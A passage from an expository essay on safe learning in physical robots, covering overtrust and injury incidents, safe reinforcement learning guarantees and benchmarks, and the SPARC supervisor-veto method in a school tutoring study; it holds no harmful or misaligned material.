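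Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, found even stronger compliance. A robot guided each participant to a meeting room, but guided half of them badly. A few minutes later the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. All 26 participants followed the robot, although they could have left through the door they had entered. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) adds that in further tests, some people followed the robot even after an experimenter had told them it was broken, and some obeyed when it pointed to a dark room blocked by furniture. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, so its mistakes did not come from learning, but the participants did not know that.

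A learning robot's mistakes may drive away some people it could have helped, while others keep following it into danger. Designers therefore can't count on people to notice that a robot is unreliable and protect themselves.

### Injuries and near misses

Humanoid robots have hurt several people since 2025, besides the man with the injured nose. In December 2025, a G1 that was copying human movements in real time kicked an engineer during a test, according to *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (OECD, 2025), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor. Another entry, *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* (OECD, 2026), records that a humanoid collided with and injured an elderly spectator in Chengdu. In Xinjiang, a G1 performing a spin kick at a public show hit a child in the stomach but did not seriously injure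 the child, according to *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026).

Robert Gruendel, former principal robotic safety engineer at the robot maker Figure AI, claims in a lawsuit that a malfunctioning robot punched a steel refrigerator door, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a gash a quarter of an inch deep. According to Futurism, the company fired Gruendel days after he warned executives that the robots could fracture a human skull.

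None of these accounts mentions that a robot was learning at the time. The H1 near miss and the injured nose seem to have involved policies the robots had already learned, if Liv and Chen are right. The robot that kicked the engineer was imitating a person's movements, which requires no change to its policy. The reports on Chengdu and Xinjiang do not explain how the robots chose their movements.

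Few injuries have therefore been documented from robots that were learning at the time, but this is weak evidence that such learning is safe, because few robots have learned by trial and error among the public. The company Humanoid believes that its work, published in 2026, is the first demonstration of camera-based reinforcement learning on production humanoids in real working conditions. Near misses in private laboratories may also never become public. The alleged one at Figure AI became known through a lawsuit, and the H1 video became known because Liv posted it and asked people to share it to help pay for repairs.

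## What would it mean to guarantee safe behaviour at every step of learning?

Senft wanted a robot's behaviour to be acceptable from the first moment of learning. To guarantee this, an engineer has to decide which events count as violations, how often the robot may cause them, and whether the limit applies during training or only afterwards. Many guarantees in safe reinforcement learning research are weaker than they sound, because they permit some violations or cover only the finished policy.

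### Three levels of safety

*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) sorts safety guarantees into three levels. All three use a cost function c. In its simplest form, c_t is 1 if the robot does something unsafe at step t and 0 otherwise. The designer chooses the numbers p and d. An episode is one run of the task, such as one child's game.

| Level | Condition | What it allows |
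|---|---|---|
| III: hard limit | c_t ≤ 0 at every step | No violations |
| II: limit on probability | P(c_t ≤ 0) ≥ p at every step | A violation with probability up to 1 − p at each step |
| I: limit on expected cost | E[c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + …] ≤ d | Many violations in one episode, if the average over episodes stays low enough |

Simple penalties for unsafe actions also belong to Level I, since they discourage violations but don't rule them out. Brunke and colleagues note that robots often mix the levels. For example, the limits on a robot's motors are usually hard, while the limits on where it goes may be soft.

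The limit on expected cost is the weakest of the three conditions in the table, but it is also the most widely used, according to Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a set of simulated tests for safe reinforcement learning. Its standard form is the constrained Markov decision process, which adds one or more costs, each with its own limit, to an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, write the goal with one cost as:

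maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here J(π) is the policy's expected total reward and J_C(π) is its expected total cost. Both totals usually include the discount factor γ, which is awkward for safety because it gives later harm less weight. With γ = 0.99, an injury at step 500 adds less than 1% as much to the total cost as the same injury at the start.

Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by summing costs without a discount. They also describe stricter limits that fit the same framework. A designer can cap the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds some amount, or cap the average cost of the worst episodes, for example the worst 5%, so that many good episodes cannot offset a few terrible ones.

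A limit on cost does not cover harms that the cost function leaves out. Ray and colleagues discuss the criticism that constraints only move the problem of describing good behaviour from the reward to the cost. They reply that a cost is more likely to carry over between tasks, because a rule against hitting people is the same whatever the robot is building. This argument is convincing for physical harm but less so for a robot's remarks, because their effect depends on when the robot makes them.

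A designer can apply any of these limits only to the finished policy or to every policy the robot uses while learning. Brunke and colleagues argue that robots need both. A guarantee that covers only the finished policy doesn't protect the children who interact with the robot while it is still learning.

### How much harm a limit permits

If a designer limits a robot tutor to an average of 0.01 harmful contacts per episode, about one episode in 100 may include a contact. A tutor that plays with 20 children a day could therefore hurt one every five days. The same limit would permit ten contacts in one episode out of 1,000.

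Limits on probability can mislead too, because small risks add up. If each step carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of a violation and the steps are independent, the probability of at least one violation in 10,000 steps is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 63%

A tutor that acts four times a minute takes about 42 hours to reach 10,000 steps, while a motor controller that acts 60 times a second takes under three minutes. To keep the risk over 10,000 steps to 1%, the risk per step would have to be about one in a million. Real steps are not independent, so violations may come in clusters. With clustering, fewer episodes contain a violation, but those that do are worse.

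Showing by testing that a risk is this small takes a very large number of trials. A robot that harmed someone in 1 trial out of 1,000 would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without harm. So 3,000 harmless trials show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Showing that it is below 1 in a million would take about three million harmless trials.

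Those trials also apply to a single policy. Each time the robot learns something, its policy changes, and the count strictly has to start again. Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, make better use of test runs. They estimate which regions of states are safe, with upper and lower bounds on the probability of a violation, and then train the policy further in the states where the two bounds disagree. Their bounds assume that the robot's training runs are representative of its runs in use. That assumption could fail if a robot tutor moves to a new school where the children play differently.

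### Algorithms that trade reward against cost

The simplest way to discourage unsafe actions is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward, but the right penalty is hard to guess. Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a circle wider than the area it was allowed to occupy. The robot earned a high reward with a penalty of 1 but spent much of its time outside the permitted area, and when the penalty was 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

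Lagrangian methods adjust the penalty automatically. They look for a policy π and a multiplier λ that solve

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

In practice, the algorithm alternates between improving the policy with the current λ and updating λ:

new λ = max(0, λ + α(J_C(π) − d))

The step size α controls how quickly λ changes. When the robot's cost is above the limit, λ rises and penalises unsafe actions more heavily. When the cost is below the limit, λ falls and the robot can pursue more reward.

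The weakness is that λ rises only after the robot has exceeded the limit. Suppose the limit is 25, the robot's current cost is 75 and α is 0.02. Each update raises λ by 1, so if a multiplier of 5 is needed to change the robot's behaviour, the robot breaks the limit for five rounds of training. Achiam and colleagues saw this with the four-legged robot, which roughly kept to its limit until it learned to run at around the 350th round. Its cost then spiked because running increased the reward for violations faster than the multiplier could grow. Starting with a very high multiplier kept simpler robots within the limit but could greatly reduce their reward. Methods of this kind can be expected to produce a safe policy only once training has converged.

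Achiam and colleagues designed constrained policy optimisation (CPO) to keep to the limit throughout training. Each round has four steps:

1. The robot runs its current policy and records the rewards and costs.
2. From these records, the algorithm estimates how small changes to the policy would affect both totals.
3. Among policies close to the current one, it picks the one with the highest predicted reward whose predicted cost is within the limit. It works out a new multiplier from scratch each time, so there is no lag.
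4. It checks the new policy against the recorded data and takes a smaller step if the predicted cost is too high. If no nearby policy meets the limit, it makes a change that only reduces cost.

The predictions are reliable only near the current policy, which is why CPO makes small changes. Achiam and colleagues prove that if step 3 is solved exactly, the new policy's cost satisfies

J_C(new π) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

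The number δ limits how far the policy may move in one round. The number ε is the largest change in expected total cost, over all possible starting states, that could come from following the new policy for one step and the old policy from then on.

The bound can be very loose. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the extra term is about 1,400ε. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total can't exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative unless ε is below about 0.07. It also bounds an average, so even a tight version would be a Level I guarantee. In Achiam and colleagues' simulations, CPO did much better than the bound guarantees, and its cost stayed close to the limit.

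### Violations during training

Two years later, OpenAI released *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated tests for robots that must stay within safety limits while they train. Ray and colleagues used it to compare CPO with Lagrangian methods on 18 tasks, in which robots had to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes without entering danger zones or hitting obstacles. The limit was an average of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. The table gives each method's results as a percentage of PPO's, a standard algorithm with no safety limit.

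| Method | Final reward | Final cost above the limit | Cost over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| PPO with a Lagrangian multiplier | 24% | 2.6% | 24.5% |
| TRPO, a similar algorithm, with a multiplier | 33% | 1.8% | 26.5% |
| CPO | 78% | 59% | 65% |

This reversed the earlier result. CPO exceeded the limit on almost every task, which Ray and colleagues attribute to approximation errors. Ray and colleagues also left out a component that Achiam and colleagues used to predict unsafe states, although the original experiments suggest that CPO came close to its limit even without it. The Lagrangian methods ended up roughly within the limit but gave up most of the reward.

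The last two columns of the table are not directly comparable, because one counts only the cost above the limit and the other counts every unsafe step. But they show how little the finished policy reveals about safety during training. The limit was also generous. A robot could meet it exactly throughout a typical ten-million-step training run and still take 250,000 unsafe steps. Ray and colleagues point out that common algorithms that learn only from recent experience must keep having unsafe experiences to learn about them.

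Newer methods have not solved the problem. Tomilin and colleagues tested seven safe learning methods on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, again with a limit of 25. The Lagrangian version of PPO finished within the limit in 23 of the 24 cases, but earned the highest reward of any safe policy in only two. P3O had the best safe policy in eight cases but broke the limit in seven. Learning from camera images, as many real robots must, lowered rewards and made the limit harder to meet. On five of the eight tasks, nothing the researchers tried learned a useful policy from images.

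Tomilin and colleagues also measured four of the methods during training on the easiest level. In one task, a simulated humanoid had to move forward without exceeding a speed limit. All four methods ended within the cost limit, but three had exceeded it earlier in training. P3O's excess, averaged over all of training, was larger than the limit itself. The fourth, FOCOPS, kept to the limit but barely learned the task. On two navigation tasks, all four had noticeable violations because the robot had to discover what was unsafe before it could avoid it.

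Setting a stricter safety limit does not reliably improve safety. In *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025), lowering the limit from 25 to 2 made the Lagrangian version of PPO worse at both the task and safety. In *CAPSULE* (2026), the Lagrangian version of TRPO had the most violations of any method on a one-legged hopping robot, and earned more reward because it ignored the constraint. *CAPSULE*'s own method greatly reduced violations over a million training steps but did not eliminate them.

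Results can be much better when the limit is zero and the method is designed for that limit. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports almost no safety penalties for its finished policies across 11 simulated tasks, with a worst average of 0.03 per episode. Older methods were inconsistent, and one made a four-legged robot walk backwards. Each task had 1,500 evaluation runs, and even if none had included a violation, they would have shown only that the violation rate was below about 1 in 500.

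A safety filter is software that replaces dangerous actions. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports no safety violations during training on two tasks with a valid filter. A less accurate filter let some violations through.

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, prove that with high probability their method, SOOPER, keeps expected cost within the limit in every training episode. At each step it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come. If the sum reaches the limit, a cautious backup policy takes over. They tested SOOPER on a real remote-controlled car that had to drive around three tyres. In five repetitions the car roughly doubled its reward, and its average cost stayed within the limit throughout.

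SOOPER's proof assumes a backup policy that is already safe and a model of the robot's surroundings whose errors stay within known bounds. Engineers can approximate both for a small car and some tyres, but nobody has a model of children with known error bounds.

### Why a robot needs prior knowledge or help

Any learning method would need some assumptions like these to guarantee safety at every step. A robot might face two levers with no information about either. In one possible world only the left lever injures someone, and in another only the right one does. If the robot must pull one, then in at least one of these worlds it has at least a 50% chance of hurting someone on its first action, whatever learning algorithm it uses. It could refuse to pull either, but it would need prior knowledge to be sure that doing nothing is safe.

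No learner can be safe in every possible world without prior knowledge or help. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove a further result about asymptotically optimal learners. A learner is asymptotically optimal if, in every world that a computer could simulate, its expected future reward eventually gets as close as you like to the best available from its current position.

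Their theorem also needs what they call the No Heaven assumption, that no course of action in the real world brings near-maximal reward forever. Under these conditions, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible, which means roughly that after some point nothing the learner does could bring it about. If the event is the learner's own destruction, the learner will eventually either be destroyed or become unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call a learner in the second state incapacitated. The event could also be an injury to the robot's partner.

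The proof has two parts:

1. Suppose the learner tries some course of action, such as pulling a lever, only a limited number of times. There is another possible world that looks exactly the same up to that point, but in which pulling the lever once more brings maximal reward forever. The learner never finds out which world it is in, so in that other world it falls short of the best possible result forever. An asymptotically optimal learner can't allow this. It must therefore try everything again and again, for as long as the opportunity keeps arising.
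2. Suppose that each try has at least a probability ε of causing the disaster. The probability of avoiding it through n separate tries is at most (1 − ε)^n, which shrinks towards zero. With a risk of 1% per try, it is about 5% after 300 tries.

Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids this result by assuming that the learner can get from any state to any other. Cohen and colleagues object that this makes every mistake reversible, so there is no real danger. A robot among people can't assume that its mistakes will be reversible.

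The theorem is limited because it only concerns what happens eventually, so a robot might be scrapped long before the disaster. More importantly, hardly anyone needs a robot tutor to be optimal in every world that a computer could simulate. A designer can drop that requirement and let the robot stop exploring.

Cohen and colleagues give an example of a learner that does stop exploring. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second gives nothing until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that this time never comes. The learner maximises its expected reward, giving less weight to later rewards. At the start, trying the second action once is worthwhile because its expected value is 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for the first. If the second action still gives nothing at step 100, the probability that it ever will give a reward falls to about 1%, and trying it again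 is no longer worthwhile. The learner may miss out on a reward forever, but Cohen and colleagues consider its choice reasonable.

A learner like this is only as safe as its starting beliefs. If it wrongly believes that a dangerous action is probably harmless, it may try the action before it has any reason to stop. Safe learning is still possible under this result, but the safety has to come from somewhere other than the robot's own trial and error. For example, designers can build a robot too weak to injure anyone, which makes injury inaccessible from the start. Cohen and colleagues instead propose a learner that leaves all exploration to a mentor. They prove that the learner eventually does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often.

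### Changing the objective or the exploration

In a 2015 survey, Javier García and Fernando Fernández divided methods for safe reinforcement learning into those that change what the robot tries to achieve and those that change how it explores.

Constrained Markov decision processes, along with CPO and the Lagrangian methods, change the objective. Other methods in this family maximise the reward in the worst plausible case, penalise risk, or limit how much the total reward varies. Ray and colleagues object to methods that use only the reward, because these do not distinguish doing the task well from doing it safely. For example, limiting variation in the reward would not stop a robot from bumping into every patient in the same way, because its reward would be steady.

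A new objective alone also can't protect the first people the robot interacts with. If the robot has to learn which actions are harmful, it will learn about some of them by hurting people. An objective based on the worst case can prevent this, but only if someone has already specified which outcomes are plausible.

Methods that change how the robot explores can supply this knowledge before it acts. The robot can copy an expert, practise in a simulator, or ask for help in unfamiliar states. It can also restrict itself to actions that it can probably reverse. Ray and colleagues criticise this last rule because it excludes good irreversible actions along with bad ones. For example, a robot that followed it strictly could not give a patient a pill.

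Some methods belong to both families. SOOPER limits expected cost and also uses its backup policy to restrict what the robot tries. SPARC changes only the exploration. When the supervisor cancels an action the robot proposes, the robot can learn that the action is bad without anyone experiencing its effects.

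## Can a supervisor check every action before the robot takes it?

With SPARC, the supervisor can cancel any action the robot proposes before it starts. Senft and colleagues, who published their school study of SPARC in *Science Robotics* in October 2019, set three requirements for a social robot that learns from people:

- Its behaviour must be acceptable from the first moment of learning.
- It must learn quickly, because collecting examples from people is slow and expensive.
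- People who are not roboticists must be able to teach it as part of their normal routine.

Classic reinforcement learning fails the first two, and learning from demonstration usually fails the third.

### How SPARC works

The supervisor and the robot share control as follows:

1. At the start, the robot has no policy and does nothing on its own. The supervisor picks actions on a tablet and the robot carries them out, as in a Wizard of Oz study.
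2. The robot stores each command as an example of what to do in that state. As soon as it has some examples, it starts to propose actions.
3. Each proposal appears on the tablet and opens the correction window, a short delay before the robot acts. The supervisor can approve the action at once, cancel it, choose a different one or do nothing.
4. If the supervisor does nothing, the robot carries out the action when the window closes. Silence counts as approval.
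5. The robot adds the result to its examples, which changes what it will propose next.

SPARC adds learning to the timed veto in Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 scale of automation. The robot proposes an action and carries it out unless the supervisor objects in time. This is meant to save the supervisor work, since a supervisor whose robot proposes only good actions would have nothing to do.

SPARC does not depend on a particular learning algorithm. For the robot tutor, Senft and colleagues used a variation of nearest neighbours, a method that looks for the stored example most like the present situation. Each example contains an action, some of the 210 numbers that describe the state, and a reward. The reward is +1 if the supervisor chose or accepted the action and −1 if the supervisor refused it. When commanding an action, the supervisor also marks on the tablet which parts of the state made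 it suitable, and the robot ignores the other numbers when it compares that example with a new state.

Suppose the supervisor congratulates a child one second after a feeding and marks the time since the last feeding as relevant. One second after the next feeding, the elapsed time matches the stored example, so the robot predicts a high reward for congratulating the child. Twice a second, it makes this comparison for every action it has examples of and proposes the one with the highest predicted reward if that reward is above a threshold.

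Ignoring most of the state lets the robot learn from very few examples, but it can also mislead it. If an animal died just after the second feeding and nobody had marked deaths as relevant, the robot would rate the congratulation just as suitable as before, and the supervisor would have to cancel it.

The robot can only propose an action that it has an example of, so it explores by trying familiar actions in new situations and never picks an untried one at random from the 655 available. This makes learning much safer, but the robot will not discover a useful kind of hint that its supervisor never thought of.

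Counting silence as approval also means that the algorithm cannot distinguish a supervisor who agrees from one who is looking away. If the supervisor misses a mistake, it affects the child, and the robot stores it as a good example, which makes the robot more likely to propose it again.

### Rating actions after the robot takes them

In feedback-based interactive reinforcement learning, the robot acts first and a person then rates what it did. The rating takes the place of the reward. One common way to learn from it is to keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward for taking action a in state s, and to update the estimate after each rating:

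new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α(h + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Here h is the person's rating, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in that state. The step size α controls how far one rating moves the estimate. If all estimates start at zero and α is 0.5, a rating of −1 lowers the estimate for the rated action to −0.5, and the robot becomes less likely to repeat it.

Rating a robot's actions is a problem when it works among people, because its partner experiences each action before it is rated. The robot also can't learn from a bad rating what it should have done. If 20 of the tutor's 655 actions are appropriate at a given moment and the robot tries them in random order, it will take about 30 wrong actions on average before its first appropriate one. With SPARC, the supervisor can show it an appropriate action immediately.

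Rating actions afterwards can still work well when mistakes are harmless. In *Teachable Robots for Education* (Tarakli, 2025), primary school children taught a robot this way. The children learned by teaching, so a wrong answer from the robot gave them something to correct. They engaged more with the robot than with practising alone, and in some cases remembered more of the material. Children who knew less at the start benefited more. The child is both supervisor and partner, and nobody else is affected by the robot's errors.

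### Two early experiments

Senft first tested SPARC with ten human supervisors, who each controlled a robot that interacted with a simulated child, played by another robot. The intervention ratio, the share of the robot's actions for which the supervisor had to step in, was 0.38 when the robot learned and 0.59 when it did not. Performance was similar in both cases.

Learning reduced the supervisors' interventions by about 21 per 100 actions, or roughly a third. They still intervened in more than one in three actions, and a simulated child probably behaves more consistently than a real one.

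In the next experiment, which Senft also published in 2017 in *Pattern Recognition Letters*, 40 people taught a virtual robot to do a task in a kitchen. They used either SPARC or feedback-based interactive reinforcement learning. With SPARC, the robot failed less often during teaching and learned to complete the task more successfully. Teaching also took less time and felt like less work.

An expert teacher's robot had no failures with SPARC and an average of 3.2 with feedback, so these differences probably did not arise only because beginners are bad at giving ratings. The expert knew exactly what the robot should do, but still could not prevent its errors by rating them afterwards.

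SPARC let people both cancel actions in advance and command the right ones, and the comparison does not show how much each contributed to its advantage. The correction window was also easy to use in the kitchen because nothing there changed while the teacher was thinking, so a good action stayed good.

### A robot tutor in two schools

Children do not wait for a supervisor to decide. The study with the food-web game was the first in which SPARC taught a robot to interact with people. Senft and colleagues divided 75 children from two primary schools in Plymouth into three groups of 25:

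- With the passive robot, children received instructions at the start but no help during the game.
- The supervised robot learned through SPARC. One supervisor taught it through all 25 sessions, and it kept what it had learned from one child to the next.
- The autonomous robot used the finished policy. In place of the supervisor, a piece of software accepted every proposal after the short delay.

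The supervisor was a psychology PhD student who did not know how the algorithm worked or what the study was testing. She practised with two children, and the researchers then reset the robot's memory. She later became an author of the paper.

The autonomous robot reproduced much of her teaching. It never slid an animal all the way to its food, an action she had avoided, and it gave praise and encouragement more often than reminders of the rules. It also timed its actions like hers. Senft and colleagues compared how long after a feeding the two robots acted, for each of the five types of action with enough data. The Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit a difference than no difference, were all between 0.13 and 0.21. The researchers treat values below 1/3 as evidence that there is no difference.

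However, the two robots differed clearly in how often they gave congratulations, encouragements, rule reminders and hints. The autonomous robot was also more active, with about 56 actions of the five types per child, compared with 49 for the other robot. Senft and colleagues think the algorithm may be responsible, because a few stored examples can trigger a large share of the proposals.

Children discovered more of the correct feedings with either the supervised or the autonomous robot than with the passive one, and there was evidence against a difference between the two active robots. They also kept their animals alive longer with the supervised robot than with the passive one (Bayes factor 118), but the evidence for this effect with the autonomous robot was inconclusive (Bayes factor 2.90). Senft puts the improvements in the game at 10 to 30%.

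The game was meant to teach children what animals eat, and there the robot's help made no measurable difference. The researchers tested each child before, during and after the game and calculated the learning gain:

g = (final score − initial score) / (maximum score − initial score)

A gain of 0.12 means that the child learned 12% of what they had not known before. The average gain was 0.12 with the passive robot, 0.11 with the supervised one and 0.14 with the autonomous one. The Bayes factor of 0.15 favours no difference between the three. Children had only four short rounds to learn, so a longer course might give a different result.

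Senft and colleagues acknowledge that they compared the learned policy only with a passive robot. A hand-written policy, or even a random one, might have done just as well. The study therefore shows that a robot can pick up a person's habits in about three hours of supervised play, but it doesn't show that learning them had any advantage over these alternatives.

### Why the workload did not fall

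Senft and colleagues expected that as the robot learned, the supervisor would accept more of its proposals, cancel fewer of them, and issue fewer commands. None of these numbers changed significantly over the 25 sessions.

The supervisor's diary suggests why. In the first three sessions she mostly ignored the proposals and focused on making the robot behave well. By session 3 she was cancelling everything to avoid inappropriate actions, and noted that she was dismissing more than she wanted. From about session 4 she paid more attention but still allowed few proposals, partly because she wanted to slow the game down. She started to trust the robot around session 12, but in session 13 she wrote that it "was often suggesting good things but I was auto-skipping them". After many sessions she still tended to refuse valid proposals.

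The number of cancelled proposals is therefore a poor measure of the robot's mistakes, because it can include good proposals that the supervisor refused. Those refusals also make the robot's behaviour worse, because the algorithm stores each refused action with a reward of −1. The robot could learn not to congratulate children even when it should.

Senft and colleagues attribute the constant workload mainly to the robot proposing actions too often, which they say sometimes left the supervisor too little time to judge a proposal properly. All of these results come from one supervisor, and another might have allowed far more of the proposed actions.

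The supervisor said that her workload fell. As support, Senft and colleagues note that at the start of some sessions she typed her observations on a laptop while looking at the tablet. This suggests that the job had become easier, but it also means that she was sometimes doing something else while checking every action.

Senft and colleagues hoped that teaching a robot would help people understand and trust it, as earlier research had suggested. Tarakli tested this in a controlled study that varied how much people took part in the teaching. Greater involvement made people feel they had invested more of themselves in the robot, but it did not affect their trust, which depended more on their general disposition and how they perceived the robot. If this also holds for supervisors, a cautious supervisor will not learn to let good proposals through from practice alone.

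### What the supervisor has to get right

According to Senft and colleagues, SPARC kept the robot's behaviour appropriate throughout the teaching. But a single remark that hurt a child's feelings would not have shown up in what they measured, which was the number and timing of the robot's actions, the children's play and their test scores. Two children dropped out of the supervised group, one out of the passive group and none out of the autonomous group, too few to suggest that any of the robots made children leave.

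SPARC can keep every action appropriate only if, for every bad proposal, the supervisor knows that it is bad, notices it and cancels it in time. If the probabilities of these three things are k, n and t, each given the ones before, then the share of bad proposals that reach the partner is

1 − k × n × t

If each probability is 95%, about 14% of bad proposals get through. If the robot made 30 bad proposals in a session, the child would experience about four of them. To reduce this to one bad action every ten sessions, the supervisor could miss only one bad proposal in 300.

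The study gives reasons to doubt all three. In session 2 the supervisor wrote that she "found it difficult to know how best to respond" to the children. She understood psychology but was not a schoolteacher, and the researchers gave her no feedback on her teaching. An experienced teacher would have made fewer errors of judgement, but a method that learns only from a supervisor cannot correct mistakes the supervisor believes are right.

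The supervisor's attention was also divided if she was typing during some of the play. Senft records in the thesis that the robot carried out some actions because she had not corrected them in time. So the robot did not always behave appropriately, even in a study with one small robot, one child at a time and a supervisor with no other duties.

The supervisor was in the room and could see a child frown or fidget, which might not show up in the robot's 210 numbers. She could also supply an action when the robot failed to propose one, although a missing hint is harder to notice than a wrong one because nothing appears on the tablet.

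### How long should the correction window be?

The window must be long enough for the supervisor to read the proposal, judge it and press a button. It must also be shorter than the useful life of the action, which is the time during which the action still suits the situation. If r is the supervisor's response time, w the length of the window and L the useful life, then SPARC needs

r < w < L

If L is shorter than r, no window works. A short one lets bad actions through, and a long one makes good actions late.

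Senft and colleagues published a log of the first minute of play with the 23rd of the 25 supervised children, when the robot had nearly finished learning. It shows how tight these limits can be:

| Time (seconds) | Robot proposed | What happened before the supervisor responded | Supervisor's response | Delay (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6 | Congratulation | No feeding | Wait | 1.0 |
| 14.6 | Encouragement | Child fed the fly | Approved | 2.3 |
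| 20.6 | Congratulation | Eagle ate the bird, and the bird died | Gave a hint instead | 2.8 |
| 30.7 | Encouragement | A feeding attempt failed | Wait | 1.1 |
| 34.7 | Rule reminder | Child fed the wolf | Wait | 1.3 |
| 38.3 | Congratulation | A feeding attempt failed | Gave a hint instead | 6.1 |
| 51.4 | Congratulation | No feeding | Approved | 0.9 |
| 54.4 | Congratulation | Child fed the mouse | Wait | 1.7 |

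The robot made eight proposals, one every seven or eight seconds, and the supervisor approved two. No proposal went ahead automatically for lack of a response. In six of the eight cases, the child fed an animal or tried to before the supervisor responded.

The child made a correct feeding 0.3 seconds after the rule reminder, so the reminder was no longer needed. The congratulation at 20.6 seconds shows the danger better. It came a second after a successful feeding, when praise was reasonable, but the bird died 2.7 seconds later. If the window had been three seconds long and the supervisor had looked away, the robot would have congratulated the child just after the bird died.

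A shorter window would have caused different errors. With a two-second window, the supervisor would have responded too late to two of the six proposals she turned down. She might have responded faster if she had needed to, and one minute is very little data. A more detailed version of the log lists a reset during her longest delay, which may mean that the countdown for that proposal had stopped.

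Corrections can also be hard to learn from. In the log, the supervisor answered a proposed congratulation with "wait" at 7.6 seconds. A second and a half later, after another feeding, she ordered a congratulation herself. If the algorithm treated "wait" as a refusal, it stored a −1 and a +1 for the same action in two very similar states.

Even a supervisor who corrects the robot in time can judge only the conditions at the start of an action. The robot took about three seconds to move one animal as a hint and about four to move another, while the child kept playing. A movement that was safe when the supervisor approved it may become unsafe before it ends. A stronger robot would also need a way to stop halfway through a movement.

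### Making the window safer

Senft and colleagues suggest giving the supervisor more control over the teaching, for example by letting them adjust the learning algorithm's settings. A supervisor who feels rushed could then have the robot propose fewer actions. This would make proposals easier to notice and judge, but a congratulation would still stop being relevant just as quickly.

A designer could also change what silence means. Suppose a proposal is right with probability p. Carrying out a wrong action does harm H, and leaving out a right one loses a benefit B. If the supervisor says nothing, the robot should act only if pB is greater than (1 − p)H, which means

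p > H / (H + B)

A wrong encouraging remark might do as much harm as a right one would do good, so the robot should make the remark if it is more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrong movement would do 99 times as much harm as a right one would do good, the robot should be more than 99% sure before it moves. Few learning robots can estimate their own reliability that precisely, so it makes sense to require a supervisor's explicit approval for any action that could injure someone.

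This rule does not always make silence safe. If the action is a reminder to take medicine, B may be large, and a supervisor who has left the room will never approve it. If the supervisor doesn't answer, the robot could call someone else.

The tutor's software could also have withdrawn stale proposals. It recalculated the state twice a second, so it could have checked, just before acting, whether the action was still the best one available. That would have prevented the congratulation after the bird's death if deaths were among the features it compared. Another option is to announce actions earlier. If the robot predicts that a child will finish a feeding in two seconds, it can ask for approval of the praise in advance. This requires predicting what children will do, which is difficult.

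A supervisor still can't check every movement of a fast machine. The tutor's supervisor approved whole actions, such as moving the mouse closer to the wheat, and other software worked out how to move it. A controller that sends 60 commands a second to a robot's motors leaves less than 17 milliseconds between them, which is too little time for a person to judge each one. A supervisor can decide which actions such a robot takes, but something other than the supervisor has to keep each movement safe.

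More recent robots that learn from corrections have mostly dealt with speed by letting people intervene after the robot has started acting. When Amin and colleagues taught robots to assemble boxes and make espresso in 2025, experts corrected mistakes by taking over partway through an attempt. This suits tasks where a person can repair the mistake, such as a badly folded box. A remark that has upset a child is much harder to take back, so a social robot has a greater need for checks before it acts.

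### Rating SPARC on the three properties

SPARC's main strength is appropriateness. The supervisor's judgement is available from the first action, before the robot has learned anything, and the partner is spared every error the supervisor catches. But the robot's appropriateness depends on the supervisor's skill and attention, as it does under remote control. SPARC adds a danger, because a remote-controlled robot does nothing when its operator stops paying attention, whereas a SPARC robot continues with its own proposals.

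The tutor was adaptive in that it learned quickly from a person with no technical training, who could correct it at any time while supervising. The school study did not test whether the robot could personalise its behaviour. It built one policy from 25 children and mainly compared groups. When the robot ran autonomously, it used that policy without further corrections, so the supervisor could no longer improve it.

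Autonomy is the hardest property to rate because it differed greatly depending on whether the robot had a supervisor. In the logged minute, the supervisor commanded three of the robot's five actions and explicitly approved the other two, so by the usual measure the robot's autonomy was zero. Proposals were waiting for her response for about 17 seconds of that minute. Three such robots would have kept her busy for at least 50 seconds of every minute, even if no two made proposals at the same time.

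Without the supervisor, the same policy ran with full autonomy and children played about as well, but nobody could cancel a bad proposal any more. Two adults still stayed in the room during those sessions.

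## Can a supervisor check only some of the actions?

The supervisor in the SPARC school study had to judge a proposal every seven or eight seconds. A robot would need much less of her time if she dealt with only a few of its actions. To select those actions, the robot can ask for help when it is unsure, or she can watch it act freely and take over when something looks wrong.

### Robots that ask when they are unsure

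Chernova and Veloso (2014), in *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy*, describe a method they first published in 2009. The robot learns from demonstrations and makes two checks before each action:

- It finds the most similar state among its examples. If the distance to that state is more than three times the average distance between neighbouring examples, the present state is unfamiliar.
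- It compares its confidence in the chosen action with a threshold. Low confidence often means that the supervisor chose different actions in similar states.

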